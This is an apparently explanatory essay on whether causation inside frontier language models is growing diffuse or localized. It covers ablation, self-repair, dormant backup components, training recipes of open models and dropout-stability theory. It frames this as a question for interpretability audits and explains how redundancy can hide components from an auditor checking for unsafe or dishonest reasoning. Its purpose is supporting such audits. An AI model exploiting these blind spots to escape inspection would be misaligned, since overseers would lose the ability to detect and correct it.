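# Whether causation in frontier AI models will grow more diffuse or more localized

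## What it means for causation to be diffuse or localized

A large language model is a neural network that takes in a text and computes a score for every token (a word or a piece of a word) that could come next. Many internal components contribute to each score. Causation is localized when a small set of these components is necessary for a given output, so that switching the set off removes the output, and diffuse when no small set is necessary. Causation in the same model can be localized on one task and diffuse on another. The balance may also be shifting over time, because developers keep changing how they train, enlarge and compress frontier models (the most capable models of their day), but the direction of any shift is an open question.

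Whether causation is diffuse or localized matters most to people who audit models from the inside. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) lists monitoring AI systems for signs of cognition related to dangerous behaviour among the goals of mechanistic interpretability, the study of the mechanisms inside neural networks. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, says it increasingly applies its interpretability methods to real models, which makes unsafe behaviour or dishonest reasoning easier to detect. In a circuit-level audit, the auditor looks for the components behind an unwanted output, switches them off and checks whether the output changes. If causation is localized, this works roughly as intended. If it is diffuse, the auditor can switch off one component after another, see almost no change, and wrongly conclude that none of them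 mattered. *Representation in large language models* (2025) points out that behaviour that survives an intervention may be overdetermined, meaning that it had more causes than it needed, so its survival does not show that the component played no role.

### How components add up to a score

Most current language models are transformers. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes a transformer as a stack of layers. Each layer has several attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward block (or MLP), which consists of neurons and works on one token position at a time. Every head and block reads from a running vector, the residual stream, and adds its output back into it. After the last layer, a fixed matrix converts the vector into a raw score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary,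 and a final step converts the logits into probabilities.

Components add their outputs to a vector, which the model rescales and then converts linearly to logits. The scale depends on everything in the vector, so researchers usually hold it at its value from the undisturbed run. The logit of any token is then exactly a sum of one term per component, plus a term for the input itself.

A single logit means little on its own, so most studies use a logit difference, which is the score of the right answer minus the score of a chosen wrong one. In the standard example, from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), the prompt mentions that Mary and John went to a shop and then breaks off after "John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary" and the wrong one is "John". Over 100,000 such sentences, GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model from OpenAI, scores the right name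 above the wrong one by an average margin of 3.56 logits, and ranks it higher 99.3% of the time. Leaving aside a small term from the input, the margin is *m* = *a*₁ + *a*₂ + … + *a*ₙ, where each *a* is the amount that one component adds.

Ablation means replacing a component's output with something uninformative to see what changes. The replacement can be zero, an average over many inputs, or the component's output on a different input. The choice matters because later components may depend on an earlier component's average value. This may be why Wang and colleagues got noisy results when they used zeros.

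Much of the confusion about diffuse causation comes from mixing up two effects of an ablation. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) takes its definitions of them from causal inference. The direct effect of a component is the change in the output when that component alone changes and all the others keep their original values. With the scale fixed, this is the component's own term in the sum. The total effect is the change in the output when the rest of the network is free to respond. For components early in the network, the total effect is larger than the direct effect, because they contribute almost nothing to the answer themselves but much of the later computation depends on them. For later components, the total effect can be much smaller than the direct effect, even though an ablation should also disrupt whatever depends on the missing component.

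### Three models with the same margin

Suppose three models each give the right answer by a margin of 3.0 logits. In model A, one component contributes the whole margin. In model B, thirty components contribute 0.1 each. In model C, one component contributes all 3.0, but if it is removed, a backup that normally contributes nothing supplies 2.1.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
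| Direct effects in the intact model | one of 3.0 | thirty of 0.1 | one of 3.0 |
| Margin after ablating one writer | 0 | 2.9 | 2.1 |
| Total effect of that ablation | 3.0 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Made up by other components | 0 | 0 | 2.1 |
| Removals needed to reach zero | 1 | 30 | 2 |

A single ablation that tests only whether the answer survives can't distinguish B from C, because no one component is necessary in either model. B has high spread, meaning that many components share the work in the undisturbed model. C has almost no spread but high compensation, which is the portion of a lost contribution that the rest of the network makes up afterwards. Measuring direct effects distinguishes the two models, since it shows thirty small contributions in B and a single large one in C.

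*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) defines compensation, which it calls self-repair, as the change in the logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. For model C this is −0.9 − (−3.0), or 2.1. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues, 2026) calculates the same quantity, total repair, as the deficit (the direct contribution removed) minus the harm (what the output loses). Model C has a deficit of 3.0 and a harm of 0.9, so the rest of the network repairs 70% of the damage. McGrath and colleagues measured about the same percentage in the middle layers of a 7-billion-parameter model.

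Philosophers had already described both patterns before researchers studied them in transformers. Model B is like an election won 11–0, where no single vote made the difference. Chockler and Halpern note in *Responsibility and Blame* that ordinary speech calls the cause in such a case somewhat "diffuse". Model C is like their example of preemption, in which Suzy's rock shatters a bottle an instant before Billy's equally accurate rock would have.

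Chockler and Halpern also define a cause's degree of responsibility as 1/(*N* + 1), where *N* is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on that cause. Each voter in the 11–0 election gets 1/6, because five others would have to switch sides first. If the outcome is that the right answer stays ahead, the component in model A gets 1, each component in B gets 1/30, and the main component in C gets 1/2. This measure is useful, but it does not distinguish spread from compensation. In a model where two components write 1.5 each, each would also get 1/2, even though the model has no backup.

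Mueller (2024) argues in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* that methods which ablate one component at a time systematically miss redundant causes. He adds that causes in neural networks usually sum, so each has a measurable effect and can be found. The causes in Model B sum in this way. But Mueller also notes that, in practice, circuit-finding methods keep only components whose effect exceeds some threshold. An auditor who set the threshold at 5% of the margin (0.15 logits) would discard all thirty components in Model B and find nothing.

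Model C poses a different problem. Ablating the backup while the main component is working changes nothing, just as if the backup were irrelevant. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that a perfectly dormant backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant component by its activation, gradient and individual ablation in the intact model. The paper proposes removing the main component first and then testing everything else again. This takes few tests if the auditor already knows what to remove. In GPT-2 small, which has 144 attention heads, two rounds of single ablations take 287 tests. Without that knowledge, the auditor would need 10,296 tests to cover all pairs and 487,344 to cover all triples.

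Backups of this kind may not be the usual source of compensation. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that what looks like a backup switching on is often a counterweight weakening. A counterweight is a component that pushes against the answer in proportion to the signal from the main component. Suppose the main component writes 3.0, others write 2.1 and a counterweight writes −2.1, for a margin of 3.0. If removing the main component makes the counterweight fall to zero, the margin is 2.1, just as in model C. A counterweight is better for an auditor than a backup, because it and the contributions it cancels are both visible in the direct effects before any ablation.

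The word "circuit" is similarly ambiguous. Wang and colleagues define a circuit as the part of a model's computational graph that is responsible for some behaviour. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) defines it more strictly in its glossary, as a subset that can fully recreate the behaviour on its own. This tests sufficiency, whereas localization is about necessity. In model C, the main component passes the test alone, but removing it leaves most of the margin intact. A small circuit that reproduces a behaviour is therefore weak evidence that the behaviour is localized, so Wang and colleagues also check for completeness, meaning that the circuit includes everything the model uses for the task.

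*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) traces most incompleteness in circuits to how contributions combine. In what the paper calls an ADDER gate, the inputs sum, as in model B. In an OR gate, any one input is enough, which is close to model C. The usual search, which corrupts components in an otherwise normal run, recovers ADDER gates in full but OR gates only in part or not at all. Restoring components in a corrupted run recovers the OR gates but misses parts of AND gates, where every input is necessary.

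### The unit of counting

These counts are meaningful only once we define what one component is. Many recent models use a mixture of experts, in which a router sends each token to a few of many feed-forward sub-networks, called experts. A task might run through a single expert with 2,000 neurons, each writing 0.0015 logits. Causation is then even more diffuse than in model B if we count neurons, but as localized as in model A if we count experts, because switching off that one expert reduces the whole margin of 3.0 to zero.

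The same thing happens in real models. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small still picked the right name when they knocked out any single feed-forward block after the first, but it could no longer do the task when they knocked out all eleven of those blocks together.

Finer units do not always make a task look more diffuse. Ahmad and colleagues studied how four instruction-tuned models of roughly 7 to 9 billion parameters judge statements true or false. One neuron in the Llama model, and a pair of neurons in each of the other three, carried between 52.7% and 56.6% of the effect on the verdict. This effect is highly concentrated, but the task is narrow and nearly half the effect lies elsewhere.

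Sharkey and colleagues doubt that neurons, attention heads or layers are the right units of analysis, since individual neurons and heads often respond to several unrelated things. Causation may therefore appear diffuse only because the researcher divided the model into parts that don't match its real structure. Auditors can't assume that a finding at one level of detail holds at another without testing it there.

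### First guesses about each trend

Several features of modern training and deployment could make causation more diffuse or more localized. The obvious first guess about the effect is much better for some features than for others.

Dropout randomly switches off part of a network at each training step. This penalizes reliance on any single component, so it should encourage the network to spread causation across components and to form backups, and training without it should localize causation. Wang and colleagues suspected that dropout caused the backup heads they found in GPT-2 small, but McGrath and colleagues found compensation in a model trained without dropout, so dropout cannot be the only cause.

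Training for a single epoch, or one full pass over the data, should also make causation more localized, because repeated passes give a network more chances to store the same item in several places. This argument is weaker, since common facts appear in many documents and are repeated even in a single pass.

Width is the number of neurons or dimensions in a layer. A wider layer has more components that can share a task or duplicate one another, which suggests more diffuse causation. But it also has more room for each feature to have its own direction, with less of the overlap that researchers call superposition, and this suggests more localized causation.

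Expert routing should localize causation at the level of experts, because most experts don't process a given token. But it gives no reason to expect that fewer neurons within the selected experts will contribute to the output.

Distillation trains a student model to match a teacher model's outputs, but does not directly train it to copy the teacher's internal structure. A smaller student also has less room for redundant components, so one might guess that causation is more localized in the student. Mueller counts the success of distillation as evidence that redundancy is common in larger models.

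Quantization stores or computes a model's numbers with fewer bits. It makes every affected component slightly inaccurate but removes none of them, so it should leave spread roughly unchanged. Pruning permanently deletes components or weights. Gupta and colleagues point out that it can delete components that would otherwise take part in repair, and a dormant backup looks like an ideal candidate for deletion. Pruning the backup from model C would produce model A, which gives the same answers as C until something else breaks.

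## How frontier models are now trained

The guess that causation is becoming more localized assumes that developers have stopped using dropout and that they train a model on each text only once. Published training recipes mostly support the first assumption, but they support the second only loosely, and less so every year.

### The decline of dropout

*Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining* (Liu, Bauer and Manning, 2025) traces the dropout rate through a series of influential models. Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues introduced dropout in 2012 at a rate of 0.5, so each training step removed about half of the affected features at random. The first transformer, from 2017, used 0.3. BERT, GPT-2 and T5 all used 0.1. The report on LLaMA, which Meta released in 2023, does not mention dropout.

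The dropout rate for language models stayed near 0.1 for several years, and then reports stopped giving it. The 0.3 figure comes from the larger of the first transformer's two versions. The base version already used 0.1, so the figures don't show a steady decline.

Dropout disappeared because developers now train models in a single pass through the data. Dropout reduces overfitting, where a model fits the particular examples in its training data too closely and does worse on new ones. A model that sees each text once has little opportunity to overfit, and Liu and colleagues found that small models trained this way did better without dropout. If developers go back to repeating data, they will again have a reason to use dropout.

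### What the open recipes contain

The best evidence on current practice comes from developers who publish their models' weights. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The larger has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active, meaning used, on any one token. The model card for *Kimi K3*, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, lists 2.8 trillion parameters, with 104 billion active. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a model from the chip maker Nvidia. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes six models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, including a flagship with 375 billion parameters, 23 billion of them active.

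| | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Nemotron 3 Ultra | Kimi K3 | K2-Horizon flagship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layers | 61 | 108 | 93 | 61 |
| Width | 7,168 | 8,192 | 7,168 | 6,144 |
| Routed experts per layer | 384 | 512 | 896 | 192 |
| Routed experts active per token | 6 | 22 | 16 | 8 |
| Neurons per routed expert | 3,072 | 5,120 | 3,072 | 1,792 |
| Pretraining tokens | 33 trillion | at least 16 trillion | not given at launch | 15.1 trillion |
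| Precision | 4-bit experts, introduced in post-training | largely 4-bit from pretraining on | 4-bit weights from fine-tuning on | 16-bit training, with 8-bit and 4-bit copies for serving |

All four are mixture-of-experts models. Nemotron's layer count probably overstates its depth relative to the others, because the count for an earlier model in the same family includes attention and feed-forward blocks as separate layers.

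Neither *DeepSeek-V4* nor *K2-Horizon* lists dropout among its pretraining settings. Both give details as small as the number of warm-up steps, so the developers probably did not use dropout. Both do use weight decay, at values between 0.06 and 0.1. Weight decay steadily shrinks a model's weights but, unlike dropout, never makes the model work with some of its components switched off.

Numerical precision has changed faster. A 4-bit number can take at most 16 values, and developers used to round a model to 4 bits only after training it. Nvidia pretrained Nemotron 3 Ultra in a 4-bit format, but kept the last 16 layers, the attention projections and some other parts in higher precision. DeepSeek and Moonshot introduced 4-bit weights later in training, through quantization-aware training, in which the model adjusts to the rounding as it learns. Users receive DeepSeek's smaller model, V4-Flash,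 in much the same form. *DeepSeek-V4-Flash on AMD gfx90a* (2026) describes a version with 4-bit routed experts and mostly 8-bit weights elsewhere.

Researchers usually study how quantization affects causation by comparing a model before and after rounding. They can't make this comparison for Nemotron 3 Ultra, because it was trained mostly in 4-bit arithmetic. An auditor of such a model should examine the low-precision version directly, since a 16-bit relative would be a different model with a different training history.

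Distillation has also moved away from the textbook setup, in which a small student model learns from a large teacher. DeepSeek first trains separate specialists in areas such as mathematics and coding, each starting from the base model. It then trains a single model to match all of them on text that this model generates. Moonshot does something similar with nine specialists, according to *Kimi K3*, notes by Diogenes / Oratis on the K3 report. The K2-Horizon team combines the weights of its flagship's five specialists, and uses distillation from several teachers only for its smallest model, which has 0.9 billion parameters.

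A student that starts from the same base model as its teachers has as much room for redundant components as they do. The argument that distillation localizes causation therefore mostly fails for these flagship models, though it still applies to the smaller models that developers distil from larger ones.

### What developers leave out

Anyone who downloads a model can read its architecture from the files. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) used Kimi K3's files to count 69 layers with one kind of attention and 24 with another. The paper also notes that the attention layout of a 2.4-trillion-parameter model, previewed three days after K3's announcement, was still undisclosed.

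Weights do not record the training history in the same way. A configuration file does not show how often a document recurred in the data, or whether the developer used dropout for the first trillion tokens and then turned it off. The localization argument depends on these facts. The K3 launch statement from Kimi (2026) gives neither a dropout setting nor a token count. *DeepSeek-V4* lists the broad types of text in its corpus but does not give their proportions or the number of times any of the text repeats.

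Even a developer that publishes a good deal about its training can omit details needed to reproduce it faithfully. *UE5M3 FP4 Block Scaling for Stable Language Model Pretraining* (2026) describes an attempt to train an 8-billion-parameter model based on an Nvidia recipe. The experimenters could match the arrangement of blocks and the optimizer settings exactly. But Nvidia had not released the data examples or mixture weights, so they used their own mixture, and they also had to choose the random seed and the limit on gradient size themselves.

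K2-Horizon is the main exception. Its developers released the pretraining data, training logs, code and 380 checkpoints, and they describe data pipelines as the part of development that open releases most rarely disclose. Although K3 is more capable, K2-Horizon is a much better subject for studying how repetition in the data relates to redundancy in the model.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google do not publish the width, depth or dropout settings of their leading models. An auditor inside one of these companies could look them up, but outside auditors have to extrapolate from open models and may be unable to see the training differences that matter most.

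### A single pass over repetitive data

Judged by token counts alone, the open recipes are consistent with single-pass training. DeepSeek describes a corpus of more than 32 trillion tokens and trained its larger model on 33 trillion. Four of the K2-Horizon models share a corpus of 22 trillion tokens, and each was trained on 21.9 trillion.

About 10 trillion of the tokens that the K2-Horizon team prepared for pretraining are synthetic, meaning that software, mostly other language models, produced them. The released datasets include rewrites of existing text and mathematics recast as dialogue. Moonshot did something similar for K3's predecessor, Kimi K2. *Read on Kimi-K2* (2025), a researcher's notes on the technical report, describes how the company rewrote knowledge text in chunks and turned mathematics into "learning notes". Such data may contain the same fact in a dozen wordings, even if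 the model is trained on each sequence only once.

Rephrasing therefore exposes a model to the same fact repeatedly, which training in a single pass was supposed to prevent. It is an open question whether the model then stores several copies of the fact or one copy that works for every wording, and the answer could differ between facts and skills.

Later training adds to the uncertainty about how much text a model saw twice, because token totals alone do not show repetition. *Kimi K2.5* (2026), for example, reports training on about 15 trillion tokens of text and images on top of the 15.5 trillion tokens already used to train Kimi K2.

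Outright repetition is becoming more attractive too, because developers' computing power is growing faster than the supply of good text. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured how much a model gains from seeing old data again. They trained models of 23 to 361 million parameters for between 1 and 16 epochs, and compared each run with single-epoch runs of the same model on fresh text. A token in the second epoch was worth between 0.87 and 1.02 of a fresh one. Later epochs were worth less. The number of epochs at which repeated tokens fell to half the value of fresh ones, on average, was roughly

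*R* ≈ 2.7 × (*D*/*N*)^0.24

where *D* is the total number of training tokens, repeats included, and *N* is the number of parameters outside the embedding tables. At 20 tokens per parameter the limit is about five epochs, and at 300 it is about ten.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro trained on roughly 670 tokens per active parameter, or 21 per total parameter. The formula gives about 13 epochs for the first ratio and 6 for the second. Chai and Xiong tested neither mixtures of experts nor anything close to this size, so these results only tentatively suggest that a developer short of text could make several passes over the same text before the repeats lost most of their value.

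In separate runs on a fixed corpus, Chai and Xiong found that the best number of epochs fell from about 15 for a model of 127 million parameters to about 4 for one of 2 billion. When the amount of unique data grew in step with the model, the best number barely changed. Frontier models may therefore repeat a source that doesn't grow with them, such as a small stock of excellent mathematics, less often than small experiments would suggest, though still several times.

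### Regularization comes back, mostly at the input

Researchers who study repeated data have turned back to regularization, the family of methods for preventing overfitting that includes dropout.

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Entropy-Guided Token Dropout*, gave pretrained models extra training on 100 million tokens of mathematics, mixed with general text. For the same total amount of training, 30 passes over the mathematics gave clearly better results than one. In a longer run, accuracy peaked at around 50 passes and then fell sharply. Their remedy, EntroDrop, hides some of the most predictable tokens in the input, and more of them as training goes on. On models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, it beat several alternatives, including weight decay and ordinary dropout on the models' hidden features.

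Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a more extreme case in *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*. They trained a 150-million-parameter model from scratch on only 75 million tokens, about a fortieth of the recommended amount. With plain repetition, the loss (the error on unseen text) fell to 4.015 at epoch 16 and then rose. Replacing 15% of the input tokens with random ones lowered the minimum to 3.841 and delayed it to epoch 28. The best combination used a lower rate of random replacement, read some sequences backwards and sometimes predicted tokens further ahead, and it reached 3.805.

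The successful methods in both papers alter the input and leave every head and neuron switched on, so their success doesn't show that dropout is returning or that causation will become diffuse again. Training with hidden or scrambled tokens encourages a model to use more of the surrounding text, but it doesn't directly discourage dependence on a single component, since that component is always there. The older kind of dropout does discourage such dependence, but it was one of the methods that lost in the EntroDrop experiments.

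One frontier-scale recipe has adopted something closer to the older kind. The *ERNIE 5.0 Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese company Baidu, describes a trillion-parameter model that handles text, images, audio and video. The report mentions BPE dropout, which randomly varies how the tokenizer splits words. This is another change to the input, and Chai and Xiong found that it helps with repeated data only when repetition is heavy. Much more relevant here is what Baidu calls elastic training:

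- With a probability of 25%, training uses a shallower network with some layers left out.
- With a probability of 20%, the router can choose only from a random subset of the experts.
- With a probability of 20%, each token goes to fewer experts than usual.

If these draws are independent, the complete network is in use only 48% of the time (0.75 × 0.8 × 0.8).

Baidu removed layers during training mainly to get smaller models from the same run, not to reduce overfitting. But the effect on training doesn't depend on the motive, so by the same reasoning that applies to dropout, ERNIE 5.0 should depend less on any single layer or expert than a model trained without this method. Baidu reports near-full performance with 53.7% of the usual active parameters and 35.8% of the total. That fits the prediction, though it doesn't show how computation is distributed within the full model. An auditor who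 removed one layer from ERNIE 5.0 and saw little change would learn very little about that layer, because Baidu trained the model to tolerate such removals.

The frontier models with detailed open recipes appear to train without classic dropout, which randomly removes individual features. If dropout also includes randomly removing layers and experts, some frontier models already use it.

### Whether width is still growing

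The two kinds of width, the size of the residual stream and the number of neurons in each layer, have come apart.

*Kimi K2* (2025) describes a model with 1 trillion parameters, and its successor K3 has 2.8 trillion. The project's documentation for *Kimi K2* lists a residual stream of 7,168 dimensions, and K3's is the same size. Moonshot added parameters by increasing the number of layers from 61 to 93, the routed experts in each layer from 384 to 896, and the neurons in each expert from 2,048 to 3,072. A layer of routed experts now has about 2.75 million neurons, up from 0.79 million, and three times as many neurons process each token as in K2.

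The K2-Horizon family shows the same separation between parameter count and width at a smaller scale. Its dense 32-billion-parameter model is 5,120 dimensions wide. Its 36-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model is half as wide and performs nearly as well after training on the same data. The flagship has about ten times as many parameters as either, but is only 6,144 dimensions wide.

Many more neurons now write to a residual stream whose width has stopped growing. Predictions about superposition in "wider networks" therefore need to specify whether "wider" refers to the number of neurons or the width of the stream. A theory in which both grow together does not describe the step from K2 to K3.

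Some developers are changing the residual stream. DeepSeek-V4 carries four parallel streams, which quadruples the stored state, although each layer still reads and writes vectors of the original width. Between layers, the model mixes the streams with weights that depend on the input. Kimi K3 uses "attention residuals", which let a layer vary how much it takes from earlier depths. An auditor can still break a logit in such models into one term per component, but has to hold these mixing weights fixed as well as the final scale. Holding more of the network fixed means that a component's direct effect predicts less well what happens when the auditor removes that component.

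Training compute figures do not reveal a model's width either. "Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier" (Anthropic, December 2026) reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ training operations. This limits the product of model size and training data but does not determine the models' shape. Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, for example, have the same width and number of layers, but by the usual estimate of six operations per active parameter per token, pretraining took about 3.0 × 10²⁴ operations for Kimi K2 and about 9.7 × 10²⁴ for DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

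For a circuit-level audit, the number of components may matter more than either width. If every layer of Kimi K3 has the 96 attention heads listed on its model card, the model has 8,928 heads, compared with 144 in GPT-2 small. Testing every pair of heads for hidden backups would take about 40 million ablations, compared with 10,296 for GPT-2 small, and would still leave the roughly 82,000 routed experts untested.

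## What theory predicts as networks widen

Kimi K3 has about three and a half times as many routed neurons in each layer as Kimi K2, and simple arithmetic suggests that this kind of growth makes causation more diffuse. If a layer's output is the average of the contributions of *N* neurons, none vastly larger than the others, each neuron carries about 1/*N* of the output. Switching one off then changes the output by about 1% in a layer of 100 neurons and about 0.01% in a layer of 10,000.

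The argument partly assumes its conclusion, because if the output is an average of similar contributions, no single neuron can account for most of it. The argument also covers only the removal of one neuron. The effect of removing thousands at once depends on how training has distributed the computation among them.

### Removing most of a layer

Shevchenko and Mondelli (2020), in *Landscape Connectivity and Dropout Stability of SGD Solutions for Over-parameterized Neural Networks*, analyse a network with one hidden layer of *N* neurons. Its output for an input *x* is

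*ŷ*(*x*) = (1/*N*) × [*a*₁σ(*x*, *w*₁) + … + *a*ₙσ(*x*, *w*ₙ)], with *n* = *N*

where σ(*x*, *w*ᵢ) is the response of neuron *i*, given its incoming weights *w*ᵢ, and *a*ᵢ sets how much that response counts. The network learns by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which adjusts the weights a little after each example. It sees each example once and trains without dropout. These are the same two conditions that, on the first guess, should localize causation.

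After training, the experimenter keeps *M* neurons, switches off the rest, and divides by *M* instead of *N* so that the output is still an average. If the loss hardly changes, the network is "dropout stable", a slightly misleading name for a network that never trained with dropout. Shevchenko and Mondelli proved that, with high probability and for small enough training steps, the loss changes by at most a quantity of order

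√(log *M* / *M*)

The bound does not depend on the network's original width. Ignoring constants, the factor is about 0.21 when 100 neurons remain and 0.03 when 10,000 remain. The same bound therefore applies to a network that starts with 20,000 neurons and loses half of them as to one that starts with 2 million and loses 99.5%.

The proof treats the surviving neurons as a random sample. In a very wide network, each neuron responds to the average behaviour of the others and hardly at all to any single one, so the trained neurons behave almost like independent draws from a single distribution. Similarly, the accuracy of an opinion poll depends on how many people answer and very little on the size of the country.

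The result for deeper networks is weaker. The bound becomes √((*d* + log *M*)/*M*), where *d* is roughly the dimension of the input, so the survivors must far outnumber the input dimensions for the bound to be small. The proof also assumes that the first and last layers stay fixed at their random starting values.

Real networks show the effect outside these conditions. Shevchenko and Mondelli trained all the layers of several image classifiers, using a different loss function, and then removed half the neurons from each layer. With 3,200 neurons per layer, the error rate rose from under 2% to about 3% on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and from under 14% to just under 16% on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. With 12,800 neurons, the rise was 0.35 percentage points for a two-layer network on MNIST, but 3.6 points for a four-layer network on CIFAR-10. *Mean-field analysis for heavy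 ball methods* (2022) extends the theory to SGD with momentum, and reports that removing a random half of the neurons again did steadily less damage as the networks widened.

### Where the theorem stops

The theorem applies to squared error, whereas language models train on cross-entropy. It also requires mean-field scaling, in which the output is an average over neurons and the learning rate grows with *N* so that each neuron's weights still change appreciably during training. None of the proofs covers a transformer.

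The constants are a more serious weakness in theory. The full bound includes a factor *K*e^(*KT*³), where *T* is the number of training steps multiplied by the step size. If *K* were 1, this factor would be 2.7 at *T* = 1 and about 3,000 at *T* = 2. With 10,000 survivors, the bound at *T* = 2 would allow the loss to change by about 90, which is too much for the bound to be useful.

In the experiments, though, longer training made little difference to stability, so the exponential may come from the method of proof. In *Propagation of Chaos in One-hidden-layer Neural Networks beyond Logarithmic Time*, Glasgow, Wu and Bruna (2025) explain that it arises because a finite network starts out slightly different from its infinitely wide idealization, and the usual proofs let that difference compound at the fastest possible rate. For some problems in which the network must recover a simple hidden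 rule, they proved that the required width grows only polynomially with the input dimension, even over long training.

The condition that matters most for an auditor is that the experimenter must choose which neurons to remove without looking at the trained network, because auditors choose after looking. Suppose 100 neurons in a layer of 10,000 each contribute 300 before averaging, and the others contribute nothing. The margin is 3.0. A random half of the layer includes about 50 of the important neurons, so after rescaling the margin is still 3.0, give or take about 0.3. Switching off the 100 important neurons reduces it to zero. The layer therefore passes a test of random removal even though 1% of its neurons are jointly necessary.

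Averaging still makes that necessary set larger as the layer widens. If no neuron can contribute more than 300 before averaging, removing a margin of 3.0 takes at least 100 neurons in a layer of 10,000 and at least 10,000 in a layer of a million. The theory thus predicts that causation will spread over more neurons as layers widen, but the necessary share of the layer can stay at 1%.

The bound also applies to the average loss over all inputs. If the loss on any input is at most 1, a change of 0.03 in the average could mean complete failure on 3% of inputs. An unwanted behaviour could be much rarer than that, so it could depend on a few neurons without violating the theorem.

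Networks of ordinary width often lack the predicted stability. In *When Are Solutions Connected in Deep Networks?*, Nguyen, Bréchet and Mondelli (2021) trained classifiers without dropout or other explicit regularizers. They removed a random half of the neurons from a chosen layer and from every later hidden layer, and kept the best result from 200 random choices, each with the best rescaling they could find. Removals near the output did little harm, but the loss rose sharply once the removals reached the first few layers. Networks with two hidden layers needed about 2,000 neurons per layer to be stable on MNIST, and 3,000 were far from enough on CIFAR-10.

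Much narrower networks passed when Nguyen and colleagues retrained the connections from the surviving neurons to the output. About 200 neurons per layer were then enough for MNIST and 500 for CIFAR-10. The surviving neurons evidently held the information the task required, but the rest of the network could not use it without this retraining. So an auditor who finds the same information in two places should not assume that one is a working backup for the other.

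Nguyen and colleagues also cite earlier work in which a classifier trained with dropout became dropout stable. That supports the first guess about dropout, at least for networks of moderate width. *Phase Diagram of Dropout for Two-Layer Neural Networks in the Mean-Field Regime* (Chizat, Marion and Yesbay, 2025) gives a reason to expect less from dropout in very wide networks. In a two-layer network with squared error, dropout acts in part as a penalty on the squared size of each neuron's contribution, which makes precise the idea that it discourages reliance on single components. The paper proves that this penalty survives in the limit of infinite width only if the learning rate shrinks at least as fast as 1/width and dropout leaves only a few neurons on at each step. Training under those conditions would be impractically slow.

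At practical learning rates, dropout in these wide networks has the same effect as computing the gradient with every neuron on and then updating only a random subset of them. If that carries over to transformers, which is uncertain, the move away from dropout has changed causation in wide models less than one would first guess.

### Copies within a layer

The dropout-stability theorem does not establish what the surviving neurons have in common. In *Redundant representations help generalization in wide neural networks*, Doimo, Glielmo and colleagues (2021) studied the last hidden layer of several image classifiers. They kept a random subset of neurons, switched off the rest of the layer, and measured the error without retraining, repeating this 500 times for each subset size.

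Above a certain size, a random subset acted as a copy of the whole layer:

| Task | Neurons in the layer | Neurons in one copy | Approximate number of copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odd or even digits (MNIST) | 512 | about 50 | 10 |
| Photographs in 10 classes (CIFAR-10) | 512 | about 100 | 5 |
| Photographs in 100 classes (CIFAR-100) | 1,024 | about 200 | 5 |

Doimo and colleagues counted a subset of a layer's neurons as a copy only if it classified the training images with almost no errors and a linear formula could reconstruct the whole layer's activity from it almost perfectly. Whatever the formula missed had to look like independent noise. Beyond the critical size, extra neurons improved the classifier as repeated measurements improve an estimate, and the remaining excess error fell as one over the square root of the number of neurons.

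These copies have no fixed boundaries, because nearly any random group of neurons of the right size can serve as one. In the CIFAR-10 network, switching off a random 80% of the layer would still leave a complete copy. The copies formed without dropout, which would have trained the network to tolerate such losses.

The copies also required weight decay and zero training error. When Doimo and colleagues trained the same CIFAR-10 network without weight decay, the copies did not appear. The full network reached zero training error at about epoch 160, and the subsets caught up over the next 20 epochs. Networks that stopped training too early had no copies. Doimo's 2025 thesis, *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks*, lists both conditions as necessary.

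The experiments do not test whether this extends to language models, so that has to be inferred. The frontier recipes with published settings include weight decay, so they meet the first condition. Single-epoch training does not meet the second, because the model has to predict each text before it has learned from it, and a sentence usually has several reasonable continuations, which keeps training error well above zero. Copies of this kind should therefore be rare in a model trained on each text only once.

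Repeated data moves a model towards the second condition, because the model can start to memorize particular texts. If the inference holds, a return to multi-epoch training would make causation more diffuse even without dropout. The effect might also be uneven, because a developer who repeats a small set of mathematical texts many times could produce redundancy for that material and little for anything else.

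### When there is no room for copies

The second condition points to a more general argument about capacity. If a network has more to learn than it can store, a neuron that duplicates another takes up space that could hold something new. Training reduces the loss further by using that neuron for the new material, so no capacity is left for duplicates.

Doimo and colleagues' results on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs, fit this argument. They widened a standard classifier, ResNet50, until its last hidden layer had 8,192 neurons, four times the usual number. The network still misclassified about 8% of its training images, and the researchers found no copies. Even half the layer's neurons could not properly reconstruct the whole layer. The layer was very wide by the standards of the CIFAR networks, which suggests that width matters only relative to the difficulty of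 the task.

Text probably strains a model's capacity more than photographs do. A few words are very common and many are rare, a pattern known as Zipf's law, so a model that has learned the common material always has rarer material left to learn. *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model* (Enoch and Dohmatob, 2026) studies a toy language model that predicts each token from the previous one alone. Width is the only limit on this model's performance, and the model can have too little of it even for such a simple task. The loss calculated from width, vocabulary size and the steepness of Zipf's law closely matched experiments on two collections of real text.

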